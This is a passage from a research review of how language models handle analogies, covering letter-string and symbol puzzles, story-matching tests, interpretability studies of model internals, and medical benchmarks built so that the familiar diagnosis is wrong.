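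Several checks suggest that the code made the difference. The version that could use code scored no better than ordinary GPT-4 when told not to use code. GPT-4 scored somewhat higher when asked to reason in words before answering, but still lower than both the people and the version with code. A second invented alphabet gave nearly the same results as the first, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised Hodel and West's published problems.

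The finding that the model with code matched people is based on only 120 problems attempted by the model, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. The errors listed in the 2024 paper imply that the model got 40 of 60 one-place problems right and 30 of 60 two-place problems. It failed all 20 problems that involved replacing a wrong letter, and 14 of the 20 that involved sorting. People's scores followed a broadly similar pattern.

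Many of these errors were reasonable answers under a different reading of the example. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the invented alphabet, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. In the 2024 paper, 23 of the model's 50 errors followed a valid alternative rule, as did a similar share of people's errors. Historical precedents have the same weakness because one case rarely settles which lesson to draw. The Second World War, for example, can support both the lesson of Munich and the lesson of Versailles.

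Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation. They argued that a solver needs to know only that q comes after r, not that r is the twelfth letter, and that the shuffled alphabet was meant to test whether a model could apply the idea of "next" to a new order. Their comprehension check supports their argument. When asked which letter came after another in a shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was always right, and it was almost as reliable at naming the letter before.

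However, the 2025 version of the reply reports a different check, in which GPT-4 had to say how far apart two letters were. It was right only 10.8% of the time. Both results can be true, because GPT-4 could find the next letter when told to look for it but could not reliably tell, when shown k and w, that one came right after the other. Recognizing that relation is the second step in solving the problem, and the disagreement is partly about whether this step counts as analogy. Webb and colleagues treat it as a preliminary that supplies the material for the analogy. But finding relations is a large part of analogy, and a solver who can't see how k relates to w has not found the relation to carry across.

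Critics might also say that the code turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues answer that people do this too, and that the purpose of analogy is to understand something new through something familiar. This seems right as far as it goes, particularly because the model chose the conversion itself. Users care about whether the whole system gets the answer, and many of them use a model with a code tool.

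The reply therefore refutes Hodel and West's strongest claim, because a model that only reproduced its training text could not have solved new problems once it had a way to look up positions. It is a weaker defence of GPT-4's reasoning in general, because GPT-4 also failed when the blank in a digit matrix was moved, a change that doesn't shuffle any list. Code also helps only when the relevant relations can be expressed as numbers, and the relation between a patron state and its ally rarely can be.

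### Children, Greek letters and a row of symbols

If counting were the only problem, a model that could navigate an unfamiliar alphabet should be able to solve analogies in it. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* They gave 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models the same five short problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols that began with an asterisk, an at sign and a percent sign.

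The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, but Stevenson and colleagues first released it in 2024. The four models in their main comparison also date from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemma 2 27B.

| Average share correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
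| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children on puzzles in the Latin alphabet but much worse on puzzles with symbols. The children did no better than most of the models in the Latin alphabet, but changing the alphabet did not affect the children's performance.

The separate test of neighbouring letters gave mixed support to the counting explanation. Llama did poorly at finding neighbours in the symbol list, which may explain its poor analogies with symbols. Claude 3.5 found neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy scores fell, so this ability was not enough to maintain them. All four models could still apply rules about repetition to symbols, which makes sense because doubling a symbol doesn't depend on the order of the list.

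The models sometimes copied a letter from the example instead of applying its rule. If a b changes to a c c, then g h should change to g i i, but they sometimes answered g c c. Such literal copying made up between 5% and 21% of each model's answers, and none of the people's. An adviser would make the same kind of mistake, with higher stakes, if it used a razor company as an example and told a drone maker to sell razor blades.

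Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to models in general. First, the models could write no more than about ten tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, so they had no room to work through a problem, whereas people could look back at the alphabet for as long as they liked. Second, the symbols did not follow the order of Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. When Stevenson and colleagues rearranged them to match it, Claude 3.5 rose from 40% to 72% in a smaller test, the same as its score for Greek, but GPT-4o did not improve. Claude's failure on symbols was therefore at least partly due to their unfamiliar order, although few people would recognise the Unicode order that helped it.

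### Scores in November 2026

The models in these studies are now old, and the best recent scores are far higher. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five newer models 1,200 problems in a shuffled alphabet, half one-place and half two-place.

| Share correct | One-place problems | Two-place problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
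| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

On two-place problems, the human baseline was 51.5%. GPT-5.4 scored nearly twice that, while GLM-5.3 scored well below it. Models on sale at the same time differ by almost 70 points, so general claims that "language models" can or can't solve these puzzles are no longer much use.

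Averages also hide large gaps between tasks. On the two-place problems that involved replacing a wrong letter, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right, GLM-5.3 got 7%, and even Kimi-K3 got only 48%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst at sorting, with 30%. GPT-4 with code also failed at these two tasks in 2024. Some of the answers marked wrong may again reflect valid alternative readings, because Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each problem. GPT-5.4's lowest score on any two-place task was 93%.

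GPT-5.4 was also more accurate when it reasoned more before answering. On one-place problems, it scored 89.33% at OpenAI's low reasoning setting and 99.17% at the high one. Across companies, however, taking longer did not always mean higher accuracy. GLM-5.3 was the slowest of the five models on these problems, at about 64 seconds each, and also the least accurate.

The human baseline deserves limited weight. Long and colleagues took it from Webb and colleagues' 97 online participants, who earned $3 for a session of at most ten minutes. Hodel and West's students did much better on the same kind of problem. GPT-5.4's score is impressive even by the students' standard, but it is "twice as good as people" only in comparison with the hurried online participants.

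A more serious limitation is that the study used a single shuffled alphabet from a published benchmark. Public code repositories have held problems of this kind, with answers, since 2023, so a model trained later may have learned from them. GPT-4's similar scores on two different alphabets in 2024 were evidence against memorisation, but no such check exists for GPT-5.4. It would be easy to run with a newly shuffled alphabet. Long and colleagues also did not use symbols, so their results don't show whether newer models would match the children in Stevenson and colleagues' test.

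### From letters to advice

GPT-5.4's result makes it hard to argue that language models can only complete patterns in familiar material. Unless the model had memorised this alphabet, it found a relation in one example and applied it correctly to letters in an order that contradicts almost everything in its training text. An adviser needs this skill to see that a jet engine contract could guide a drone maker.

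But the puzzle leaves out much of what an adviser has to do. The source appears right next to the target, so the model doesn't have to retrieve a precedent or choose between rival ones. The puzzle also prints the alphabet, which in effect gives the model a complete and accurate list of the relations in the problem. The drone maker has no such list, and its hardest task is to find out that repair costs matter and who bears them.

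Most importantly, the example applies in every problem across the six tasks, so a model that relied on every example could score 100%. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about structure-change failures, such as recommending several rays to a hospital that owns one machine.

Advice usually concerns familiar things described in ordinary language, so GLM-5.3's trouble with shuffled letters doesn't show that it would give poor advice about leasing. That trouble does suggest caution when a client's situation reverses what is normally true. Wu and colleagues found a related weakness with ordinary sentences, in problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of statements. The 2023 models were right more often when the statements were true in the real world, and when the conclusion either followed and was true or didn't follow and was false. They apparently judged some arguments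 by whether the conclusion sounded right.

A wrong comparison can also lead to a right answer, which an accuracy score alone can't detect. To catch such cases, the benchmark *ARCANA* (2026) scores the answer and the analogy behind it separately, for people as well as for GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Unlike letter strings, real cases also include irrelevant details and doubtful facts. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, added both to a set of number matrices. They first made the matrices larger, with ten columns instead of three and values up to 1,000 instead of 10. GPT-4's accuracy on values that followed an arithmetic rule dropped from 74% to 8%. Two reasoning models lost much less accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, dropped from 86% to 60%, and DeepSeek R1 dropped from 75% to 66%.

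They then added ten irrelevant attributes to each cell, such as background patterns that followed no rule. This lowered the score on whole problems from 81% to 70% for o3-mini (at its medium setting) and from 83% to 77% for R1. In another version, cells gave probabilities for several possible values, and the true value had only a 51% chance. With this change alone, o3-mini scored 76% and R1 scored 63%.

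With both changes together, o3-mini fell to 17% and R1 to about 23%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Both models still got more than 40% of the arithmetic values right, so they had not lost track of the rules altogether. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the models may have struggled to track several uncertain possibilities at once, or that the long, complicated prompts may have hidden the patterns. These were early reasoning models, and newer ones may do better. Neither change alone lowered scores nearly as much as the two combined, so a test that adds them one at a time could make an adviser look safer than it is.

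## Analogies between stories and what happens inside the models

Advice is about people with goals and events with causes, so tests that use stories and ordinary words are closer to it than letter strings and number matrices, which have rules but no subject matter. Some researchers have also examined the numbers that models compute while solving such problems. When a model picks the wrong comparison, this work may help show whether it never represented the right one or represented it but didn't use it, which can't be determined from test scores alone.

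### Which story fits better?

Lewis and Mitchell gave 18 story problems written by Gentner and colleagues to GPT-4 and about 240 people. In one, a mule called Julius sees pears that look rotten and wants some to check whether they are. He can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver then reads two stories about a girl called Cindy in a record shop and chooses the better analogy, or answers that they are equally good.

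In the right answer, Cindy thinks some records look bad, wants to buy them to test her hunch, can't afford them and is disappointed. In the wrong one, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. Both stories contain a low opinion, an obstacle and a disappointment, but the obstacle leads to the low opinion only in the wrong one.

| Share correct | Right story first | Right story second | Both orders | Right story paraphrased |
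|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 72% | 86% | 72% |
| People | 78% | 78% | 78% | 70% |

GPT-4 answered every problem with the stories in both orders, and on five of the 18 its answer depended on which story came first. The order made no difference to people's answers. GPT-4 still scored higher than people on average, so the average alone would not have revealed this order effect.

Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often matched the original story sentence by sentence. For example, "These pears seem to be rotten" in the original became "These records look really bad" in the correct story. When they reworded the correct stories to remove this similarity but kept the events the same, GPT-4's score fell by 14 points and people's by 8, which suggests that both had relied partly on the wording. With so few stories, the difference between the two drops could easily be due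 to chance.

In these problems, a surface match never competes with a structural one. Cindy and her records appear in both candidates, so neither has characters or a setting more like the mule's, and the original wording favoured the right answer. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a harder set of 360 questions. One candidate story was analogous to the source but shared few of its nouns, while the other shared many nouns but was not analogous. A model got credit only if it chose correctly with the candidates in both orders, so guessing would score 25% and always choosing the story with familiar nouns would score zero.

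Llama-2-13B got 42% right, Qwen2.5-14B got 55% and Gemma-2-9B got 61%. (The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) These small models clearly did not rely only on the nouns, but they still got 39% to 58% of the questions wrong.

Newer and larger models do much better on a related test. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories that crowdworkers wrote to illustrate proverbs. Two stories match if they illustrate the same proverb. In one pair, an entrepreneur in one story looks back in tears on the struggle to start a business, and a village presenter in the other wins respect after repeated setbacks. Each model read one story and rated how well 20 others matched it. Some of the 20 resembled the first story on the surface but had a different moral.

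Given one right and one wrong story, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each rated the right one higher 89% of the time. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did so 49% and 45% of the time, no better than chance. McGovern and colleagues had first tried the usual format, with one right and one wrong candidate, and found it trivially easy.

The 89% combines wrong stories that looked similar with wrong stories that did not, so it doesn't show how often a surface match was chosen over the right story. A shared proverb is also a looser link than a shared causal structure. "Slow and steady wins the race" fits both a patient investor and a patient runner, but they may succeed for different reasons.

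### Turning words into symbols

Musker and colleagues tested whether people and language models could carry a relation from words to symbols. If "square" becomes C C C, "rectangle" becomes c c c and "circle" becomes C C, then "oval" should become c c. The solver has to notice that a rectangle is a stretched square and an oval a stretched circle, and that stretching a shape turns capitals into small letters. None of the strongest models tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 405B) did significantly worse than the human participants, mostly students at Brown University.

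Musker and colleagues then reordered the same examples so that "square" no longer came just before "rectangle". People did as well as before. In the basic version, the models' odds of giving the expected answer had been about half of people's, a gap small enough to be chance. After the reordering, their odds were about a fifth of people's for GPT-4, a sixth for Claude 3 and a tenth for Llama.

Adding an irrelevant example, such as "pillow" becoming A P, lowered scores by around 25 percentage points for both people and models. The models differed from people when all the words were unrelated, as in "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug". The solver could ignore these words and complete the pattern in the symbols. When shown only the symbols, people and GPT-4 completed the pattern about 90% of the time, and Claude 3 about 80%. With the unrelated words included, scores were lower than in the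 basic version by about 15 points for people, 50 for Claude 3 and 60 for GPT-4.

So GPT-4 could find the pattern but mostly failed to when meaningless words accompanied it. People also did worse when the first three words formed a sensible series and only the last was unrelated ("lime" instead of "oval"), scoring about 50 points lower than with symbols alone. They seem to have trusted the last word because the earlier ones had been useful. A precedent that fits a new case on only the first few points might mislead people in the same way.

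In another version, solvers needed the words to find the answer. They saw that "torso" became V and "shirt" became V # V. Given that "head" became M, they had to work out that "hat" should become M # M. Other words, such as "foot" and "glove", also appeared without their partners, so someone who looked only at the symbols could not tell which pair to complete and would be right about a quarter of the time. People and Claude 3 answered about 70% correctly, and GPT-4 and Llama about 35%.

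In a second study, the symbols depended on facts about each word. A row of symbols represented each animal, with one symbol per leg, using asterisks for mammals and exclamation marks for other animals. Claude 3 matched people on all four kinds of problem. GPT-4 did worse than people when the answer depended on a number. Musker and colleagues attribute this to poor counting, which is also at issue in the dispute over shuffled alphabets.

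Newer models can preserve a relation between words better than people can. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave six models 846 problems such as "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?" People then rated on a seven-point scale how well each answer preserved the relation. For this problem, the models' answer, "shock", averaged 6.38, and the best human answer, "chaos", averaged 5.62.

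Answers from five of the six models, including GPT-5-mini, were rated higher on average than people's, by at most 0.18 points. The models had this advantage because some people gave odd, poor answers. It disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers.

The parallelogram in the title comes from a theory that treats words as points in space. If you start at "explosion" and take the same step that leads from "enigma" to "puzzlement", you should end near a good answer. The models' answers fitted this pattern better than people's did, which helped to explain their higher ratings. Choosing words similar to "explosion" did not help to explain them. However, Liu and colleagues took the positions of the words from a separate program, so their result describes the models' answers, not how the models produced them.

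### Looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers, called its representation. The representations then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's representation to predict the next token. Anyone can inspect or change these numbers if the developer has published the model.

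Researchers often begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the model's internal representations, such as whether two stories are analogous. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can use attention knockout, which stops one token from drawing on another in certain layers, and check whether the answer changes. In patching, they copy a representation from one place to another, often from a problem the model solved into one it did not, and check whether the answer changes.

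Probes can mislead. McGovern and colleagues trained probes on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe scored 0.93, while the model scored only 0.18 when asked directly. The researchers conclude that the model encodes rhetorical structure that it cannot use. But ranking phrases by how close they were in the text scored 0.98, because parallel phrases usually appear together. The probe may have picked up little more than position, which the researchers had hidden from the model by shuffling the phrases in its prompt. For the proverb stories, the probe and the model both scored about 0.35, which gives no sign that the model encodes more than it can use.

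### From Jane Austen to George Orwell

Lee and colleagues used these methods to follow a relation through a model. A typical problem was "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", which the model should complete with George Orwell. They kept only problems where the model could name both authors when asked directly, so its mistakes could not be due to not knowing them. They also dropped problems that the model could solve without seeing Jane Austen's name, because it might then be completing "*1984*" with a familiar name. Qwen2.5-14B still got 1,122 of 2,600 problems wrong.

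In the knockout experiments, hiding "*Persuasion*" from the final token made little difference, but hiding "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. By those layers, the representation of "Jane Austen" seems to contain the information from the whole first pair that the answer depends on.

To find out what that was, Lee and colleagues used a kind of patching called Patchscopes. They copied the representation into a new prompt with examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", which led the model to state the relation. If the representation of "Jane Austen" contained the relation, the model would write "author of". They could read facts about the people and books whether or not the model had solved the problem, but they could read the relation much less often when the model failed.

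One weakness of the method is that the new prompt also named the other half of the pair, so the model might have worked out the relation while describing it. That would not easily explain the large difference between successes and failures, so comparing the two gives better evidence than either figure alone.

Lee and colleagues ran two further experiments to try to repair failures. In the first, they replaced the opening pair with one that had led to a right answer on another problem, such as another book and its author. If the model still failed, they copied the representation of the second item in the pair (here, the author) onto the word "as", which links the two halves of the problem.

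| Share of failures repaired | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New opening pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Copying onto "as", among those still wrong | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Both steps together | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

A better opening pair fixed about a third of the failures, which suggests the model had not extracted the relation from the original pair. The copying step fixed roughly a third of the remaining failures, so in those cases the relation was apparently available but had not reached the part of the text that needed it. Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is often as much of a bottleneck as finding it. They contrast this with people, who can usually apply a relation easily once they have it.

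The copying figures are somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best. Even so, neither repair fixed between 38% and 50% of the failures, and the experiments don't show what went wrong in those cases.

### Lining up two stories

Lee and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activations to tell whether the source story was paired with the analogous story or the look-alike. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, the probes were right 82.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents analogical structure separately from shared vocabulary.

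That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The look-alikes shared many nouns with the source and the analogous stories shared few, so a probe could score well by classifying any pair with many shared nouns as a look-alike. A convincing test would also need analogous stories with many shared nouns and unrelated stories with few.

Their second measure is more informative. For each token in the source story, it finds the token in the other story with the most similar representation, then checks whether the match also holds in reverse. The score is the number of these mutual matches divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one pair of analogous stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", although these words have little in common outside the analogy.

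When Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly, the source story aligned more strongly with the analogous story than with the look-alike, especially in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the look-alike aligned more strongly in most layers. This resembles how people map one case onto another in Gentner's theory. But Lee and colleagues did not change the alignment to see whether the choice changed too, so good alignment could be a by-product of whatever produces the right choice.

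### Concepts that don't produce the answer

A relation can be present in a model without having much influence on what it writes. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) studied simple concepts such as "opposite" in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They looked for attention heads that responded similarly to problems about the same concept, whether in English, in another language or in multiple-choice form. They then added up the outputs of the best heads to get a "concept vector". Sometimes this vector matched the right concept even when the model answered incorrectly.

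They found no such vector for "next" and "previous". The best head scored 0.75 for concepts like "opposite" but no more than 0.16 for "next" and "previous", on a scale where 1 means sorting problems perfectly by concept. The 70-billion-parameter model still named the next or previous item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, 98% of the time. It seems to have had separate ways of finding what comes next in different lists, which would help explain why shuffled alphabets caused so much trouble. But the method detects only fairly simple (linear) representations, so it could have missed a more complicated one.

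Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extended the work to seven concepts and four models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used patching to find the heads that most affected the answer, and compared these with the heads that best represented the concept. The two groups barely overlapped. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the top 20 heads from each group had none in common, and the top 100 from each had only six in common.

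The heads that drove the answer mixed the concept with the format of the question. In one experiment, the prompt contained examples of both opposites and translation into French, and ended with the word "salty". Adding the signal from these heads on English problems about opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. When the signal came from multiple-choice problems about opposites, it mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, as if the model were about to write "(a)". The concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" regardless of its source, by 35 points even when it came from multiple-choice problems.

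Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept, so they seem to strengthen a concept already present. Opiełka and colleagues suggest this may be because the concept heads either detect the task and send that information to the heads that carry it out, or act as a backup system that normally does little.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable picture of the parts of a model that do produce answers. They gave Llama 3 70B random words in patterns such as "kite moon kite, salt drum salt, leaf rope", where the next word should be "leaf". The model was right 95% of the time. Because the words were random, it could not have relied on which words usually appear together.

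Yang and colleagues traced the solution through three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers marked each word by its role, such as "the word that comes back". Heads in the middle layers predicted which role came next, and heads in the later layers looked up the word with that role. Disabling the most important heads in any of the groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. Yang and colleagues had to disable nearly all the unimportant heads in the same layers to get the same drop. Traces of the particular words remained in the roles, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

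The heads in the middle group were largely the same ones that earlier research had identified as driving answers, the kind that Opiełka and colleagues found to be tied to format. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues changed the words and kept the layout, while Opiełka and colleagues changed the layout and kept the concept. A model may therefore handle new subject matter well but still do worse when the question's format changes, as GPT-4 did when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in a digit matrix.

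### Missing or unused?

Models may represent the right relation but not use it when an easier cue is available. This is supported by concept vectors that are right when the answer is wrong, and by the failures that Lee and colleagues repaired by copying a representation onto the word "as". Another possibility is that the models never represented the relation. This fits the failures where the relation was hard to decode from the model's representations, and those that a better opening pair repaired.

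Both kinds of failure probably occur. There is fairly good evidence that models have simple relations, such as "author of" or "opposite", that they represent but don't use. The evidence is weak for stories, because the probe may have detected shared nouns, and the alignment favoured the look-alike story when the model was wrong. Relations between words are also far simpler than the causal structure of a war or a business. One of Opiełka and colleagues' seven concepts was cause and effect, but it consisted of pairs such as "rain" and "wet".

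None of the internal studies adds a tempting surface match to a problem the model can already solve and then checks whether the model still represents the relation. The nearest evidence is behavioural. GPT-4 completed Musker and colleagues' symbol patterns easily until unrelated words appeared beside them, so the words must have displaced a pattern it could find. It is unknown whether the pattern was still present inside GPT-4, because OpenAI has not published the model. Llama 3 405B can be inspected, but it was much worse than GPT-4 at completing the patterns without the words.

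Asking the model to state what causes what before it chooses a precedent might be enough to improve its advice if it represents the relation but doesn't use it. If the model doesn't represent the relation, the same request may only produce a fluent justification for the wrong precedent.

### From small models to frontier ones

All the internal evidence comes from published models with at most 72 billion parameters, most from 2023 or 2024. Their error rates are a poor guide to those of the best current models. In McGovern and colleagues' test, the small Llamas could not tell right stories from wrong ones, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually could. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 1-billion-parameter one, so extrapolating from those two would have badly underestimated the larger systems.

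The mechanisms may carry over to larger models better than the scores do. Opiełka and colleagues found the same split between representing a concept and producing an answer in two model families and across a tenfold range of sizes. Larger models could well have this split too, though it may not cause as many errors in them.

Reasoning models are a bigger departure, because the internal studies looked at how a model produces its next few words without first working through the problem in writing. A reasoning model can write down "the link is author and book" and then read it back, which might avoid the bottleneck that Lee and colleagues found at the word "as". Writing out the steps did not help much in Musker and colleagues' tests, but they tried it only with Claude 3, which is not a reasoning model.

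## Medical and moral cases changed so that the familiar answer is wrong

A model that follows a trap case's resemblance to a familiar one gets the answer wrong, whereas relying on the example never counted against a model in the letter-string puzzles.

Medicine suits such tests because a single finding can change a diagnosis, and textbooks explain which findings matter. The implicit source of the analogy is the typical patient with a disease, as textbooks and exam questions describe them, and the target is the patient at hand. The risk is what psychologists call the "Einstellung effect", in which a familiar solution keeps someone from seeing a better one.

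### A collapsed lung or a clot?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair consists of an original case and a trap case, which they made in four steps:

1. They searched 226,814 patient records for cases where the right diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally likely, within half a percentage point.
2. A language model turned each record into an account in the patient's own words.
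3. A language model found the phrase that best distinguished the right disease from its rival, and replaced it with a comparable finding that pointed to the rival. The rest of the account stayed the same.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the new account supported the new diagnosis. A pair needed at least two votes to stay in.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. In the original case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the right diagnosis is that he has a second one. In the trap case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein. Such a clot can break loose and lodge in the lungs, so the right diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism. A model without Chen and colleagues' corrective system still diagnosed a collapsed lung.

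The trap rate measures how often this happens:

Trap rate = pairs where the model got the original right and repeated that diagnosis in the trap case ÷ all pairs where it got the original right

GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 54.30% of the original cases, or about 2,923. Of the matching trap cases, it repeated the old diagnosis in about 1,516, a trap rate of 51.87%. It found the correct new diagnosis in about 849 and gave another wrong diagnosis in the remaining 558.

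The last three columns below cover only the trap cases whose originals the model got right.

| Model | Originals right | Old diagnosis repeated (trap rate) | Right new diagnosis | Another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Kimi K2 | 48% | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
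| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

All these models repeated the old diagnosis more often than they found the new one. But a low trap rate doesn't necessarily mean a model handles the change well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's trap rate was nine points below GPT-5's, yet the two found the new diagnosis equally often because Claude made more errors of other kinds. Lingshu-7B had the lowest trap rate of any model tested on its own, although it was one of the worst at diagnosis.

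Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models fall into traps more easily because they have learned the typical cases too well. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that idea, but the Qwen3 models don't. The 14-billion-parameter version had a trap rate of 54%, compared with 43% for the 235-billion-parameter version.

Some of the "wrong" answers are also not clearly wrong. A past clot makes an embolism more likely but doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, especially in a young smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs, and a doctor would normally order a scan. The three judging models only had to find the new diagnosis plausible and likely, which is a weaker requirement than finding the old one wrong. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1% of them, but they didn't diagnose the patients themselves, so there is no human trap rate for comparison.

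### Noticing the decisive finding

Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors into three kinds by reading the reasoning it wrote before each answer. In 35% of errors, the reasoning left out the decisive finding. In 43%, it included the finding but made too little use of it. In 22%, it explained the finding away, for example by inventing a mechanism that made the finding fit the old diagnosis.

The paper's introduction describes the 43% and 22% as shares of the errors in which GPT-5 had noticed the finding. This is probably a mistake, because the three figures add up to 100%, which suggests they are shares of all errors. If so, GPT-5 noticed the decisive finding in about 65% of its errors, and about two thirds of those errors came from too little analysis.

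GPT-5 did this sorting, and human experts who checked a sample largely agreed with it. GPT-5 was also one of the three models that chose which trap cases to keep, so it helped select the cases it was tested on. Each case needed two of three votes to stay in, so on average the models must have approved at least two thirds of the cases that were kept. Yet when the same three models had to make the diagnosis, they found the new answer in only 20% to 29% of the trap cases whose originals they had got right.

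The models often seem to have accepted a diagnosis they were shown but had not reached on their own. The students Gentner and colleagues tested were similarly better at judging analogies than at recalling them. The comparison is rough, because a model may also approve a suggested answer too readily.

### Trap rates for newer models

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on pregnancy and child health. Three medical specialists wrote 217 pairs of cases in the words of patients or parents, changing as little as possible within each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 82% of the original cases right and GPT-5.4 got 77%.

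| Model | Trap rate in MamaBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.8% |
| Nemotron 120B | 35.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.0% |
| GLM-5 | 50.4% |

GPT-5.4's 25.6% and GPT-5's 51.87% count different errors. Adewuyi and colleagues count any wrong diagnosis in the changed case as a failure, whereas Chen and colleagues count only a repeat of the original case's diagnosis. On the broader definition, GPT-5's rate in MedEinst would be 71%. That makes the newer models look much better, but the two sets of cases differ too much to show how much of the gap is due to progress.

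The broader definition also makes it hard to tell a trap from an ordinary error. Adewuyi and colleagues give fuller counts for GPT-4o with access to medical reference texts. It got 155 original cases right but failed the changed versions of 61 of them, a trap rate of 39%. But it failed 40% of all the changed cases, including those whose originals it also got wrong. In 36 pairs, it got the original wrong and the changed case right.

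These numbers are about what one would expect if the two cases in each pair were unrelated questions, so they are not evidence that knowing the familiar answer made GPT-4o more likely to fail. It did worse on the changed cases overall (60% right, compared with 71% of the originals), possibly because those cases were less typical or harder.

The errors were similar in kind to GPT-5's. Of the 113 failures that Adewuyi and colleagues examined, 49% missed critical information, 32% involved too little analysis, only 9% came from overthinking, and the rest were factual mistakes.

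Nobody appears to have published trap rates for the leading models released since mid-2026.

### When the right option is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice medical test. They kept the patient cases the same but replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". In one question, the option they replaced was "Reassurance". After a clinician checked that the replacement was correct, 68 questions remained.

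All six models did worse. The two reasoning models fell the least, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.65% to 83.82% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.59% to 79.41%. Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, from 80.88% to 42.65%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table don't match on which of them lost how much.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns, because the changed questions need the same medical reasoning as the originals. But the new format makes the questions harder in other ways. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to be confident that every other option is wrong, whereas normally it only needs to find the best one. Exam questions often ask for the most appropriate next step, and when that step is missing, the second best can look reasonable.

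Bedi and colleagues could have tested whether the phrase "None of the other answers" alone confused the models by putting it in place of a wrong option, or they could have removed the options and asked for a free answer. They also had no human comparison, and students may well dislike the option too. So part of the drop probably comes from the format. The format less easily explains why DeepSeek-R1 dropped 9 points and Llama dropped 38, unless some models are much more reluctant than others to pick such an option.

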